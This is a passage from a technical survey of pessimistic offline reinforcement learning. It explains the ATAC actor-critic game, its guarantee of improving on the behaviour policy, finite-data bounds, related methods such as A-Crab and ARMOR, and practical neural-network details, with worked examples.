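but nobody knows the realisability error $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ in practice. Even with $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0$, $V_{\max}=1$, a logarithm of 20 and 10,000 records, the threshold is 0.28. That admits critics whose typical Bellman error is about half the whole range of the reward. Constants of this size come from the proof technique, so a practitioner would have to choose $\varepsilon$ by trial.

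Searching all of $\Pi$ for the best worst case is also intractable. Xie and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which replaces the threshold with a penalty. The critic minimises the policy's estimated return plus $\beta$ times the Bellman error, and the policy then shifts towards the actions to which the critic assigns the highest values. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) credits this design with separating the difficulty of estimating values from that of improving the policy. Jiang and Xie note that $\beta$ stays fixed throughout, so it is not a Lagrange multiplier. The penalised problem therefore has different statistical behaviour from the thresholded one, and the user must still choose $\beta$.

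### The game

Cheng and colleagues call their method Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC). They first describe it with unlimited data from $\mu$, so that the only uncertainty concerns what $\mu$ never does. The game has two ingredients:

$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],\qquad \mathcal E(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[\big((f-\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

To compute $L$, one goes through the recorded states and compares the critic's value for what $\pi$ would do with its value for the recorded action. The second quantity is the squared Bellman error on the data. The leader and the follower then solve

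$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi,f^\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f^\pi\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f).$$

The follower looks for a critic that fits the data and makes the policy look worse than $\mu$. A larger $\beta$ makes the critic fit the data more closely.

Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism, in contrast to the absolute pessimism of the earlier problem, where the critic minimises the policy's return itself.

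### Why the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy

Assume that $\mathcal F$ contains $Q_r^\pi$ for every candidate policy and that $\Pi$ contains $\mu$. For any $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and any $\beta\ge0$,

$$\begin{aligned}
J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)&=L(\pi,Q_r^\pi)\\
&=L(\pi,Q_r^\pi)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,Q_r^\pi)\\
&\ge L(\pi,f^\pi)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f^\pi)\\
&\ge L(\pi,f^\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

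The first line is the performance difference lemma in its offline form. The second adds the Bellman error term, which is zero for the true value function. The third holds because $f^\pi$ minimises this sum over $\mathcal F$, which contains $Q_r^\pi$. The last line drops a nonnegative term. So the leader's payoff is a lower bound on the true gain over $\mu$.

At $\pi=\mu$ the payoff is exactly zero. The recorded actions are themselves draws from $\mu$, so $f(s,\mu)$ and $f(s,a)$ have the same average whatever $f$ is. Since the leader could have chosen $\mu$,

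$$J_r(\hat\pi)-J_r(\mu)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi,f^{\hat\pi})\;\ge\;L(\mu,f^\mu)=0.$$

The proof works for any tie-breaking rule. Several critics may minimise the follower's objective and give the leader different payoffs, but the third line holds for each of them, and the payoff at $\mu$ is zero for every critic. The rule can therefore change which policy the leader picks but cannot make that policy worse than $\mu$.

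The leader doesn't have to find the best policy either. Any policy with a payoff of at least zero is no worse than $\mu$, and one with a payoff of $-0.01$ is worse than $\mu$ by at most 0.01. If the follower's objective is within 0.01 of its minimum, the bound weakens by the same amount. The critic's estimates of the true values may also be badly wrong, since the argument relies only on the critic minimising its objective.

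The argument doesn't show how large the gain is. With $\beta=0$, the gain can be zero, as the following example shows. The argument also covers only expected reward, and a limit on cost requires its own critic.

### Slow, medium and fast

Suppose a delivery vehicle chooses a speed once and receives a reward. In the data, it drove slowly on 80% of trips, at medium speed on 20%, and never fast. The reward is 0.5 for a slow trip and 0.8 for a medium one, so the behaviour policy's expected reward is $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.8=0.56$. There is no next state, so the Bellman error of an action is the critic's value minus the reward. A critic can assign each action any value between 0 and 1.

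Let the new policy move probability $k$ from slow to medium, and let the critic value slow at $0.5+x$ and medium at $0.8+y$. Then

$$L=k(0.3+y-x),\qquad \mathcal E=0.8x^2+0.2y^2.$$

The follower minimises $L+\beta\mathcal E$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $x=0.625k/\beta$ and $y=-2.5k/\beta$. The follower overvalues slow and undervalues medium, and it distorts medium four times as much because the data contain a quarter as many medium trips. Putting these values back into $L$ gives the leader's payoff:

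$$L=k\left(0.3-\frac{3.125\,k}{\beta}\right).$$

The payoff is highest at $k=0.048\beta$. Since only 80% of trips were slow, $k$ cannot exceed 0.8, a cap that it reaches at $\beta\approx16.7$.

| $\beta$ | Probability of medium | Critic's value of slow | Critic's value of medium | Leader's payoff | True gain over $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
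| 10 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.072 | 0.144 |
| 16.7 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.505 | 0.78 | 0.220 | 0.240 |

Until $k$ reaches its cap, the leader stops where the critic's estimate of medium's advantage is 0.15, half the true value of 0.30. The payoff in the table never exceeds the true gain, as the proof requires.

The policy never chooses fast, whatever $\beta$ is. The data contain no fast trips, so the follower can value fast at zero without penalty. A policy that gives fast some probability must use slow or medium less often than $\mu$ does. The follower assigns that less-used action at least its true reward, because a high value there makes the policy look worse than $\mu$. Moving probability from fast back to that action therefore raises the leader's payoff by at least 0.5 per unit moved. The policy avoids fast even if fast trips would have earned 1, in which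 case the vehicle forgoes 0.2 per trip for lack of data.

In this example, the leader's total derivative, which includes the implicit term, is $0.3-6.25k/\beta$, while the ordinary gradient, which holds the critic fixed, is $0.3-3.125k/\beta$. An update that follows the ordinary gradient stops at $k=0.096\beta$, twice as far from $\mu$ as one that follows the total derivative. At that point the critic assigns equal values to slow and medium, so the leader's payoff is zero, which is still enough for the guarantee. The true gain is positive because medium is in fact better than slow.

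### Why $\beta=0$ is imitation

With $\beta=0$, the follower ignores the rewards and can use any critic in the class. If the policy moves probability $k$ from slow to medium, the follower values slow at 1 and medium at 0, so the leader's payoff is $-k$. The leader's best choice is $k=0$, which copies $\mu$.

The same happens with many states. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the leader's payoff is $-V_{\max}$ times the average total variation distance between the actions of $\pi$ and those of $\mu$ in the recorded states. (Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.) The follower then acts like the discriminator in a GAN, the network that tells generated samples from real data. Cheng and colleagues describe imitation as the most pessimistic form of offline learning. A learner that knows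 nothing about rewards can be sure of doing no worse than $\mu$ only by imitating it.

Raising $\beta$ brings in reward information gradually, which suggests a way to tune the method on a real system. One can start from imitation, raise $\beta$ in steps and stop when performance drops. If the theory holds, no policy tried this way will be much worse than the one already in use. With finite data, however, a very large $\beta$ is unsafe because the penalty also magnifies sampling error.

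The link to imitation depends on the policy moving first. Cheng and colleagues compare their game with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline algorithm that also penalises critics for assigning higher values to new actions than to recorded ones. Apart from an extra regularisation term, CQL uses the same objective in the one-step case but makes the critic the leader, solving $\min_f\max_\pi$ instead of $\max_\pi\min_f$. They prove that with $\beta=0$, CQL's critic becomes constant across actions in every recorded state, which makes a policy derived from it arbitrary.

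The delivery vehicle has this problem for every $\beta$ from 0 to about 8.3. The critic that moves first gives slow and medium the same value (0.56 when $\beta>0$), and it can give fast that value too. There is no duality gap, since $L+\beta\mathcal E$ is linear in the policy and convex in the critic, so the two orders of play have the same value. But the critic alone doesn't determine which policy to use.

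*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) later applied the idea outside control problems, using the ATAC game to interpret a training method for language models. It finds that the method's gradient contains a term that pushes the model to imitate the policy that generated the data.

### What absolute pessimism loses

Under absolute pessimism, the follower minimises $f(s,\pi)+\beta\mathcal E$ and the leader maximises $f(s,\pi)$. With $\beta=0$, the critic is zero everywhere, so $\mu$ ties with every other policy.

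Small positive values of $\beta$ cause a less obvious failure. In the vehicle example, the more often the policy uses an action, the more the follower lowers that action's value. Raising the probability of slow above $0.4\beta$, or of medium above $0.16\beta$, reduces the leader's payoff. The remaining probability goes to fast, which the critic values at zero and cannot lower further. At $\beta=1$ the policy is 40% slow, 16% medium and 44% fast. If fast trips actually earn nothing, this policy earns 0.33, compared with 0.56 for the behaviour policy. Relative pessimism avoids this failure because it counts the abandoned slow trips as a loss.

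From $\beta\approx1.8$ upwards, the two kinds of pessimism choose the same policy in this example. Absolute pessimism therefore does as well as relative pessimism when $\beta$ is well chosen, but it has no safe value at which to start searching for a good $\beta$. In one of Cheng and colleagues' hopping-robot tasks, the relative version beat the behaviour policy for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range.

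A second weakness appears when several policies depend on the same unknown. Suppose that two scenarios fit the data and that the policy in use, the reference policy, has these returns beside a new one:

| | Return in scenario 1 | Return in scenario 2 | Worst return | Worst gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| New policy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.40 |

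Under absolute pessimism, the learner chooses the new policy, since 0.45 exceeds 0.40, and loses 0.40 if scenario 1 is true. Under relative pessimism, it keeps the reference policy. Jiang and Xie discuss a third criterion, worst-case regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each scenario. Minimising this regret here gives a mixture that uses the new policy one time in nine, trading a small loss in scenario 1 for a small gain in scenario 2. Of the three criteria, only relative pessimism guarantees a result no worse than the reference.

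Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) used relative pessimism before it had that name. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, they maximised the worst-case gain over a baseline policy, with uncertain transition probabilities instead of uncertain critics. Their safety argument is the same. The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every scenario, so the largest worst-case gain is at least zero. They criticised the usual test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst return exceeds the baseline's best. In the table, even the reference policy would fail that test against itself, because its worst return (0.40) is less than its best (0.90).

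### A different reference policy

The reference policy in the ATAC game has to be the behaviour policy, because the offline form of the performance difference lemma averages over the data and so gives the gain over the policy that produced the data. Improving on the behaviour policy is sometimes not a useful goal, for example when a robot's data come from a different task.

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by making the follower a model of the environment, which can be used to compute the return of any policy. Among the models consistent with the data, the follower picks the one in which the learner does worst relative to the reference policy. If the true environment is among the consistent models and the reference policy belongs to $\Pi$, the learned policy is no worse than the reference policy, even when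 the data don't cover the reference policy.

They illustrate this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right end. All the data come from a policy that goes left, while the reference policy goes right. A standard offline learner goes left, because the data support nothing else. The relative learner faces a follower that can choose a model in which going right gives a high reward, so it must go right too to do at least as well as the reference in that model. It copies the reference without any evidence that going right is good. If the right end had contained a hazard, the learner would have copied that mistake, and the guarantee would still have held.

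### When the policy class does not contain $\mu$

The proof needs $\mu\in\Pi$ so that the leader can always choose $\mu$ and get a payoff of zero. Suppose the vehicle's software allows only deterministic policies: always slow, always medium or always fast. At $\beta=5$ their payoffs are $-0.085$, $-0.16$ and $-0.66$. The leader picks always slow, which earns 0.50, less than the 0.56 that the behaviour policy $\mu$ earns. The same happens for every $\beta$ below 6.25. Above that, the leader picks always medium and does better than $\mu$.

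The lower bound still holds, since the true gain is $-0.06$ and the payoff is $-0.085$, but the leader can no longer fall back on $\mu$. A negative payoff at the leader's best policy is therefore a useful warning, because it could not occur if $\mu$ were in the policy class.

Randomisation can also be necessary to guarantee improvement. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first of two scenarios and 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by a coin flip guarantees an expected gain of 1/2.

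This assumption probably fails in some standard tests. On datasets that include human demonstrations with a simulated robotic hand, ATAC did not improve on the behaviour policy at any $\beta$, and neither did the other offline algorithms. On the pen task, the demonstrations scored 207.8 and ATAC's final policy scored 53.1. With expert data for the same task, the data scored 105.7 and ATAC scored 136.2, so the task alone does not explain the failure. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depend on more than the current state, and that the policy class, which draws each action from a single Gaussian, can't reproduce them.

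The shape of the policy's action distribution may matter more than memory. The payoff $L$ depends only on how often each action follows each recorded state, so a policy that matches those frequencies has a payoff of zero even if the people who produced the data relied on memory. But if half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that models their actions as a single bell curve centred on the average steers into it.

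### When the critic class does not contain the true values

If the class contains only approximations, the guarantee weakens in proportion to $\beta$. Using the best available critic, whose squared Bellman error is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, in place of $Q_r^\pi$ in the proof changes $L$ by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}$ and adds a penalty of at most $\beta\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$. A simplified form of the bound that Cheng and colleagues prove is then

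$$J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\mu)-2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}-\beta\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}.$$

With $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0.0001$, the possible loss is 0.021 at $\beta=10$ and 0.12 at $\beta=1000$. A high $\beta$ penalises inconsistency heavily, and even the best critic in the class is not fully consistent, so the follower may choose a critic that fits the data better but overestimates the policy's value.

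A smaller class of critics can make the learner less cautious as well as less accurate. Suppose that slow, medium and fast mean 10, 20 and 25 km/h, and that every critic must be a straight line in speed. The follower can no longer set fast to zero without fitting the slow and medium trips worse, because any line that fits them puts fast near 0.95. The leader now has to use fast once $\beta$ exceeds 16.7, and it uses only fast from $\beta\approx27$.

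Xie and colleagues use a measure of coverage that accounts for this kind of generalisation. It is the largest ratio, over all critics in the class, between the mean squared Bellman error on the states and actions a policy visits and the same error on the data. For the policy that always drives fast, the density ratio is infinite because no record contains a fast trip. Their ratio is only about 11.6, because a line that is far wrong at 25 km/h must also be wrong at 10 or 20.

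If rewards follow the line, this is a gain, and the vehicle earns 0.95. But suppose that fast trips often end in a crash and earn 0.2 on average. The best line is then off by 0.25 for at least one of the three speeds, so $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}=0.0625$. At $\beta=30$ the possible loss in the bound is 2.4, which is useless when returns lie between 0 and 1. The leader still chooses fast. Its predicted gain over the behaviour policy is 0.21, but it earns 0.20 instead of 0.56. More data from the same behaviour policy would not correct the error, because none of it would contain a fast trip.

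## 2022 to 2026: what survives with finite data and neural networks

The guarantee that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy $\mu$ assumed unlimited data. Cheng and colleagues also proved a version for $N$ records, in which the policy can be slightly worse than $\mu$ and the possible shortfall shrinks as $N$ grows. That proof covers an idealised algorithm, and the neural-network version departs from it in several ways. On some benchmark datasets, many of the policies trained with the neural-network version were much worse than $\mu$.

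### The algorithm

ATAC starts from the uniform policy $\pi_1$ and repeats two steps for $k=1,\dots,K$. The critic responds to the current policy,

$$f_k\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;L_{\mathcal D}(\pi_k,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(f,\pi_k),$$

and an update rule then computes $\pi_{k+1}$ from $\pi_k$ and $f_k$. Here $L_{\mathcal D}$ is the average of $f(s,\pi_k)-f(s,a)$ over the records, and $\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}$ is the estimated Bellman error with the variance correction.

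The output $\bar\pi$ is a uniform mixture of all $K$ policies. It picks one at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end, so its return is the average of their returns. Picking again at every step would give a different policy, which could hit an obstacle that one of the $K$ policies passes on the left and another passes on the right.

The update rule must be a no-regret oracle. For any sequence of critics, even one that an adversary chooses in response to the policies, and for any comparison policy $\pi\in\Pi$, the average regret

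$$\varepsilon_{\rm opt}^\pi=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[f_k(s,\pi)-f_k(s,\pi_k)\big]$$

must tend to zero or below as $K$ grows. In hindsight, then, no fixed policy would have scored much better against the same critics. One such rule multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its value:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{2V_{\max}^2K}},$$

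where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Suppose the delivery vehicle's critic values slow at 0.5, medium at 0.8 and fast at 0, and $K=100$. One round then moves the policy from a third each to 33.5%, 34.2% and 32.3%.

The average regret of this rule is of order $V_{\max}\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/K}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $V_{\max}$ is 100, and with ten actions, reducing the average regret below 0.1 takes a million rounds or more, each with a fully fitted critic. The policy also depends on the sum of all earlier critics, so with neural networks the algorithm would have to store them all.

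*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same template, alternating pessimistic critic fits with this exponential update in a setting where each trajectory has only one overall score.

### Regret instead of equilibrium

ATAC can treat each critic as fixed when it updates the policy, because the guarantee of its no-regret update rule holds for every sequence of critics, including one in which each critic responds to the policy in the worst way. It therefore does not need the leader's total derivative, which accounts for how the critic will change when the policy changes.

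The theorem doesn't show that the policies reach the Stackelberg equilibrium, and in general they need not. At $\beta=5$, for example, the delivery vehicle's Stackelberg leader uses medium speed with probability 0.44, but the average policy of a no-regret rule settles at 0.68, where the ordinary gradient method also stops and the leader's payoff $L$ is zero.

This loses nothing useful, because $L+\beta\mathcal E$ is also a lower bound on the true gain over $\mu$, as proved earlier, and is tighter than $L$. At 0.68 this bound is 0.072, compared with 0.054 at the Stackelberg solution. In a one-step problem the Bellman error doesn't depend on the policy, so the no-regret rule maximises the tighter bound. With many steps the error depends on the policy through the value of the next state, so the rule is no longer exactly equivalent to maximising that bound.

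### Where the error comes from

For any comparison policy $\pi$, Cheng and colleagues split the shortfall of each round's policy as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)={}&\underbrace{\mathbb E_\mu\big[f_k-\mathcal T^{\pi_k}f_k\big]+\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[\mathcal T^{\pi_k}f_k-f_k\big]}_{\text{Bellman error}}\\&+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[f_k(s,\pi)-f_k(s,\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{regret}}+\underbrace{L(\pi_k,f_k)-L(\pi_k,Q_r^{\pi_k})}_{\text{pessimism}}.\end{aligned}$$

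One can derive this by applying Jiang and Xie's identity twice, comparing $\pi_k$ once with $\pi$ and once with $\mu$, and subtracting.

Averaged over the rounds, the regret term is $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}^\pi$. With unlimited data the pessimism term is zero or negative, as in the earlier proof. With $N$ records it can be as large as order

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{N}}+\beta V_{\max}^2\frac{\Lambda}{N},\qquad \Lambda=\log\frac{|\mathcal F||\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

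The part with $\beta$ appears because even the true value function has a small estimated Bellman error on a finite dataset, and $\beta$ multiplies that error.

The Bellman-error term depends on how poorly the follower fits the data. No critic can change $L$ by more than about $2V_{\max}$, so the follower's squared Bellman error is at most about $2V_{\max}/\beta$. Its typical error on the data is then of order $\sqrt{V_{\max}/\beta}$, and at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times as large on the states and actions the comparison policy visits.

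A larger $\beta$ reduces this error but magnifies the sampling error in the pessimism term. The two balance when $\beta$ is of order $(N/\Lambda)^{2/3}/V_{\max}$. If the critic class satisfies realisability and completeness, then with high probability

$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\bar\pi)\le\varepsilon_{\rm opt}^\pi+O\!\left(V_{\max}\sqrt{C^\pi}\Big(\frac{\Lambda}{N}\Big)^{1/3}\right).$$

The full theorem also allows the comparison policy to visit some places that the data cover poorly, and adds the critic's Bellman error in those places to the bound.

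The theorem is useful for showing what the error depends on, but its bound is too loose to certify a particular policy. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\Lambda=20$, perfect coverage, a million records and the hidden constant set to 1, the error term is 2.7, although returns lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 20 billion records, and $\Lambda$ for a neural network is far larger than 20.

The rate also assumes a policy class of fixed size. But the exponential update builds each policy from all earlier critics, so the class grows with $K$. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for this growth slows the rate to $N^{-1/5}$, the rate Xie and colleagues had already proved for PSPI. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data instead of eight times as much.

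### Improvement over the behaviour policy

When the comparison policy is $\mu$ itself, the two parts of the Bellman-error term cancel exactly, whatever the critic. If the critic class is realisable and $\Pi$ contains $\mu$, this leaves

$$J_r(\mu)-J_r(\bar\pi)\le\varepsilon_{\rm opt}^\mu+O\!\left(V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{N}}+\beta V_{\max}^2\frac{\Lambda}{N}\right).$$

The possible loss tends to zero for any $\beta$ that grows more slowly than $N$, written $\beta=o(N)$. When $\beta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt N$, the bound on this loss shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. The bound does not require completeness or an accurate critic.

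The two guarantees favour different values of $\beta$. In the example with a million records, the $\beta$ that works best against other policies is about 14. At that value the last term alone is 2.7, while at $\beta=0$ the whole sampling error is 0.45. A user who wants to avoid doing worse than $\mu$ is therefore better off with a smaller $\beta$ than someone who wants the best policy the data support.

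Both bounds apply to the mixture of the $K$ policies. If half of them earn 0.9 and the other half earn 0.3, the mixture earns 0.6 and may satisfy the guarantee, but a user who deploys only the last policy may get 0.3.

### A penalty on the average error

*Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao, 2023) showed that the slow rate comes from the squared Bellman error. The decomposition contains only plain averages of the Bellman error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. ATAC controls these averages through the root-mean-square error, which can be much larger. A squared penalty is also close to zero for small errors, so the follower always makes some error unless $\beta$ is huge.

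Their algorithm, A-Crab, keeps the rest of ATAC but penalises

$$\mathcal E^{\rm avg}(\pi,f)=\max_{\tau\in\Omega}\Big|\mathbb E_\mu\big[\tau(s,a)\,(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)\big]\Big|,$$

where $\Omega$ is a class of weights, as in StackelbergLearner. Suppose $\Omega$ contains the constant weight 1 and the density ratio $d^\pi/\mu$. Each half of the Bellman-error term is then at most $\mathcal E^{\rm avg}$. With $\beta=2$, the Bellman-error and pessimism terms together are at most

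$$L(\pi_k,f_k)+2\mathcal E^{\rm avg}(\pi_k,f_k)-L(\pi_k,Q_r^{\pi_k})\le 0,$$

because $f_k$ minimises the first two terms and the true value function makes $\mathcal E^{\rm avg}$ zero. Only regret and sampling error remain. The sampling error is of order $N^{-1/2}$, the best possible rate, and $\beta$ doesn't have to grow with the data. In the example with a million records, this replaces 2.7 with about 0.45, ignoring constants and the size of $\Omega$.

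A-Crab needs a suitable class of weights instead of completeness, for the same reason as StackelbergLearner. Its bound uses the milder coverage measure $\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[(d^\pi/\mu)^2]}$. If an action appears in one record in 10,000 and the comparison policy takes it one time in 100, the largest density ratio is 100 but this measure is about 1.4.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the slow rate can come from ATAC itself, not only from its analysis. They construct a problem, with realisability and completeness, in which ATAC with $\beta$ of order $N^{2/3}$ has at least a constant probability of falling short by order $N^{-1/3}$. The result covers only that choice of $\beta$. A-Crab has a faster rate but guarantees improvement over $\mu$ in a narrower range, $\beta=o(\sqrt N)$ instead of $o(N)$.

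The experiments support the new penalty less clearly than the theory does. Searching over a class of weights takes a lot of computation, so the practical version allows any weight between 0 and a constant $C_\infty$. This class is so large that the theorem gives no useful bound for it. The code also adds ATAC's squared penalty, because the combination worked better. The reported returns over eight runs are higher and steadier than ATAC's on several locomotion datasets, but they were obtained after trying eight values of $C_\infty$, a setting that ATAC doesn't have.

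### A model as the follower

ARMOR, the algorithm of Bhardwaj and colleagues in which the follower is a model of the environment, chooses the policy with the largest value of

$$\min_{M}\big[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\rm ref})\big],$$

its worst-case gain over the reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Here $J_M$ is the return in model $M$, and the minimum runs over a set $\mathcal M_\alpha$. This set contains every model in a class $\mathcal M$ whose loss on the data is within $\alpha$ of the lowest. This loss adds up, over the records, the errors in predicting the next state and the reward.

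If the class contains the true environment and $\alpha$ is at least a constant times $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$, then $J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\pi_{\rm ref})$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Unlike ATAC's bound, this one has no sampling-error term. ATAC estimates its payoff from samples, whereas the reference policy's gain over itself is exactly zero in every model. With $\alpha$ at its threshold, the shortfall against any other covered policy $\pi$ is of order

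$$\Big(\sqrt{C^{\pi}}+\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\rm ref}}}\Big)V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

This second bound requires coverage of the reference policy too, although the guarantee of improvement does not.

Feeding ARMOR's output back in as the new reference also cannot improve a policy indefinitely. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the best policy for any single model in $\mathcal M_\alpha$ is a fixed point, because no policy can beat it in that model and the worst-case gain of any alternative is therefore at most zero. Even a highly optimistic policy can be a fixed point, which ARMOR will return unchanged, so what counts as a good result depends on the choice of reference policy.

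The practical version of ARMOR trains one model and two critics against the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets, using a reference policy that imitates an expert and takes actions outside the data. For a range of $\beta$, ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on five. The test was lenient because "no worse" meant overlapping confidence intervals. The learned policy added a correction to the reference policy's action, so it could match the reference by learning a correction of zero.

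When ARMOR instead used an imitation of the dataset's own policy as its reference, it scored higher than ATAC's published results on nine of 21 datasets and lower on 12. ARMOR's advantage is that users can freely choose the reference policy. The ARMOR paper warns that the guarantee fails if the adversary is far from solving its own optimisation problem, which is hard to rule out with neural networks.

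### One network for every state

The exponential update adjusts each state separately. But a policy network shares its parameters across states, so a change that helps in one state can do harm in another. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* calls this problem contextual coupling.

Suppose a vehicle drives in clear weather and in fog. Medium speed is better than slow by 0.3 in clear weather and worse by 0.2 in fog, and the critic's estimates of both differences are exact. The policy has a single parameter, which sets the probability of medium speed in both conditions. Half the data come from each condition, so medium is better on average by $0.5\times0.3-0.5\times0.2=0.05$, and the update raises its probability. But a comparison policy that always drives slowly takes a route with fog 80% of the time. On that route, always choosing medium has a regret of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.3=0.10$ per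 round, and more data doesn't reduce it.

Updating the policy separately in each state keeps regret small in every state, and therefore under any mix of states, including one the learner never sees. If the states share parameters, the learner must trade off regret in some states against regret in others, and the data may have the wrong mix of states for that trade-off. Good coverage doesn't solve this, because gains in some states can offset losses in others.

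*Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* proves that the obstacle is general. It constructs two one-step problems with the same policy class and good coverage. For any update that uses only policies, critic values and other statistics of the data distribution, the average regret in at least one of the two problems never falls below a fixed constant, even with infinite data and exact critics.

The result limits ATAC's guarantee against better policies more than its guarantee against $\mu$. Regret against $\mu$ is averaged over the states $\mu$ visits, and the data follow the same distribution. A network may still fail to reach low regret for other reasons, such as getting stuck in a local optimum.

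The paper offers two remedies. Let $A_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)-f_k(s,\pi_k)$ be the critic's estimate of the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$. A small parameter change in direction $v$ changes the log-probability of that action by approximately $v^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_k(a\mid s)$ times the step size. The regret stays small if $v^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_k(a\mid s)$ matches $A_k(s,a)$ on average over the states and actions that the comparison policy visits.

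Least square policy update (LSPU) chooses $v$ by regressing $A_k$ on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_k$ over the data. Squared errors cannot cancel between states, so coverage now limits the error elsewhere. If the best fit has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon_{\rm CFA}$, the regret retains a term of order $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon_{\rm CFA}}$ however much data there is. With $\varepsilon_{\rm CFA}=0.0001$ and $C^\pi=25$, the square root is 0.05. The term vanishes when the regression can fit $A_k$ exactly, as it can when the policy and critic are suitable linear functions of the same features.

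Distributionally robust policy update (DRPU) instead minimises the largest weighted average error over all density ratios up to a chosen limit. Its leftover error is never larger than the corresponding bound for LSPU, but it requires a good estimate of the coverage ratio. If the data come from the comparison policy, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and DRPU typically reduces to a step of imitation learning. In a small simulated problem of this kind, DRPU approached the comparison policy's return, while LSPU levelled off below it.

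### ATAC with neural networks

The practical version of ATAC, by Cheng and colleagues, takes gradient steps on batches of 256 records. The critic's learning rate is 0.0005, and the policy's is a thousand times smaller. The critic can therefore come close to its best response before the policy changes much, which approximates the full critic fit in the theory. The policy follows the ordinary gradient of $L$, with the critic held fixed. Both use the Adam optimiser, which has no no-regret guarantee for neural networks.

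Fitting the critic is the delicate part. The usual method computes the target $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ from a slowly updated copy of the critic, and takes the lower value of two such copies to counter overestimation. In ATAC this became unstable when the policy's actions differed greatly from those in the data. The alternative, known as the residual method, uses the current critic on both sides of the Bellman equation. It is stable but led to poor policies. ATAC mixes the two losses equally:

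$$\mathcal E^{w}=(1-w)\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2\big]+w\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(f(s,a)-r-\gamma\bar f_{\min}(s',\pi))^2\big],\quad w=0.5,$$

where $\bar f_{\min}$ is the lower of the two slow copies. On data from a hopping robot, the critic's error diverged at $w=1$, returns were poor at $w=0$, and values in between usually did much better. This loss lacks the variance correction that the theory uses.

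After each step, a projection limits the size of the critic's weights in every layer. Without this limit, a follower with $\beta=0$ could make the policy look arbitrarily bad by scaling up its values. A second constraint keeps some randomness in the policy. The policy trains against only one of the two critics, because taking the lower of their values made it oscillate between them at small $\beta$.

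### The benchmark results of 2022

The test used 24 datasets from D4RL. Twelve come from three simulated robots that run, walk or hop, controlled by random, half-trained and expert policies in various mixtures. The other twelve come from four tasks for a simulated hand. For the hand tasks, the "human" data are demonstrations, the "cloned" data add recordings of a policy that imitates them, and the "expert" data come from a well-trained policy. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

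Cheng and colleagues trained each policy by imitation for 200,000 steps, then with ATAC for 1.8 million. They repeated this ten times for each value of $\beta$ on a grid from 0 to 256. They then chose $\beta$ for each dataset by running the policies in the simulator, so the results were not purely offline. They reported median scores for the last policy and for the best of nine checkpoints, with the best checkpoint also chosen in the simulator.

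| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC, last policy | ATAC, best checkpoint | Absolute pessimism, last policy | Best other method |
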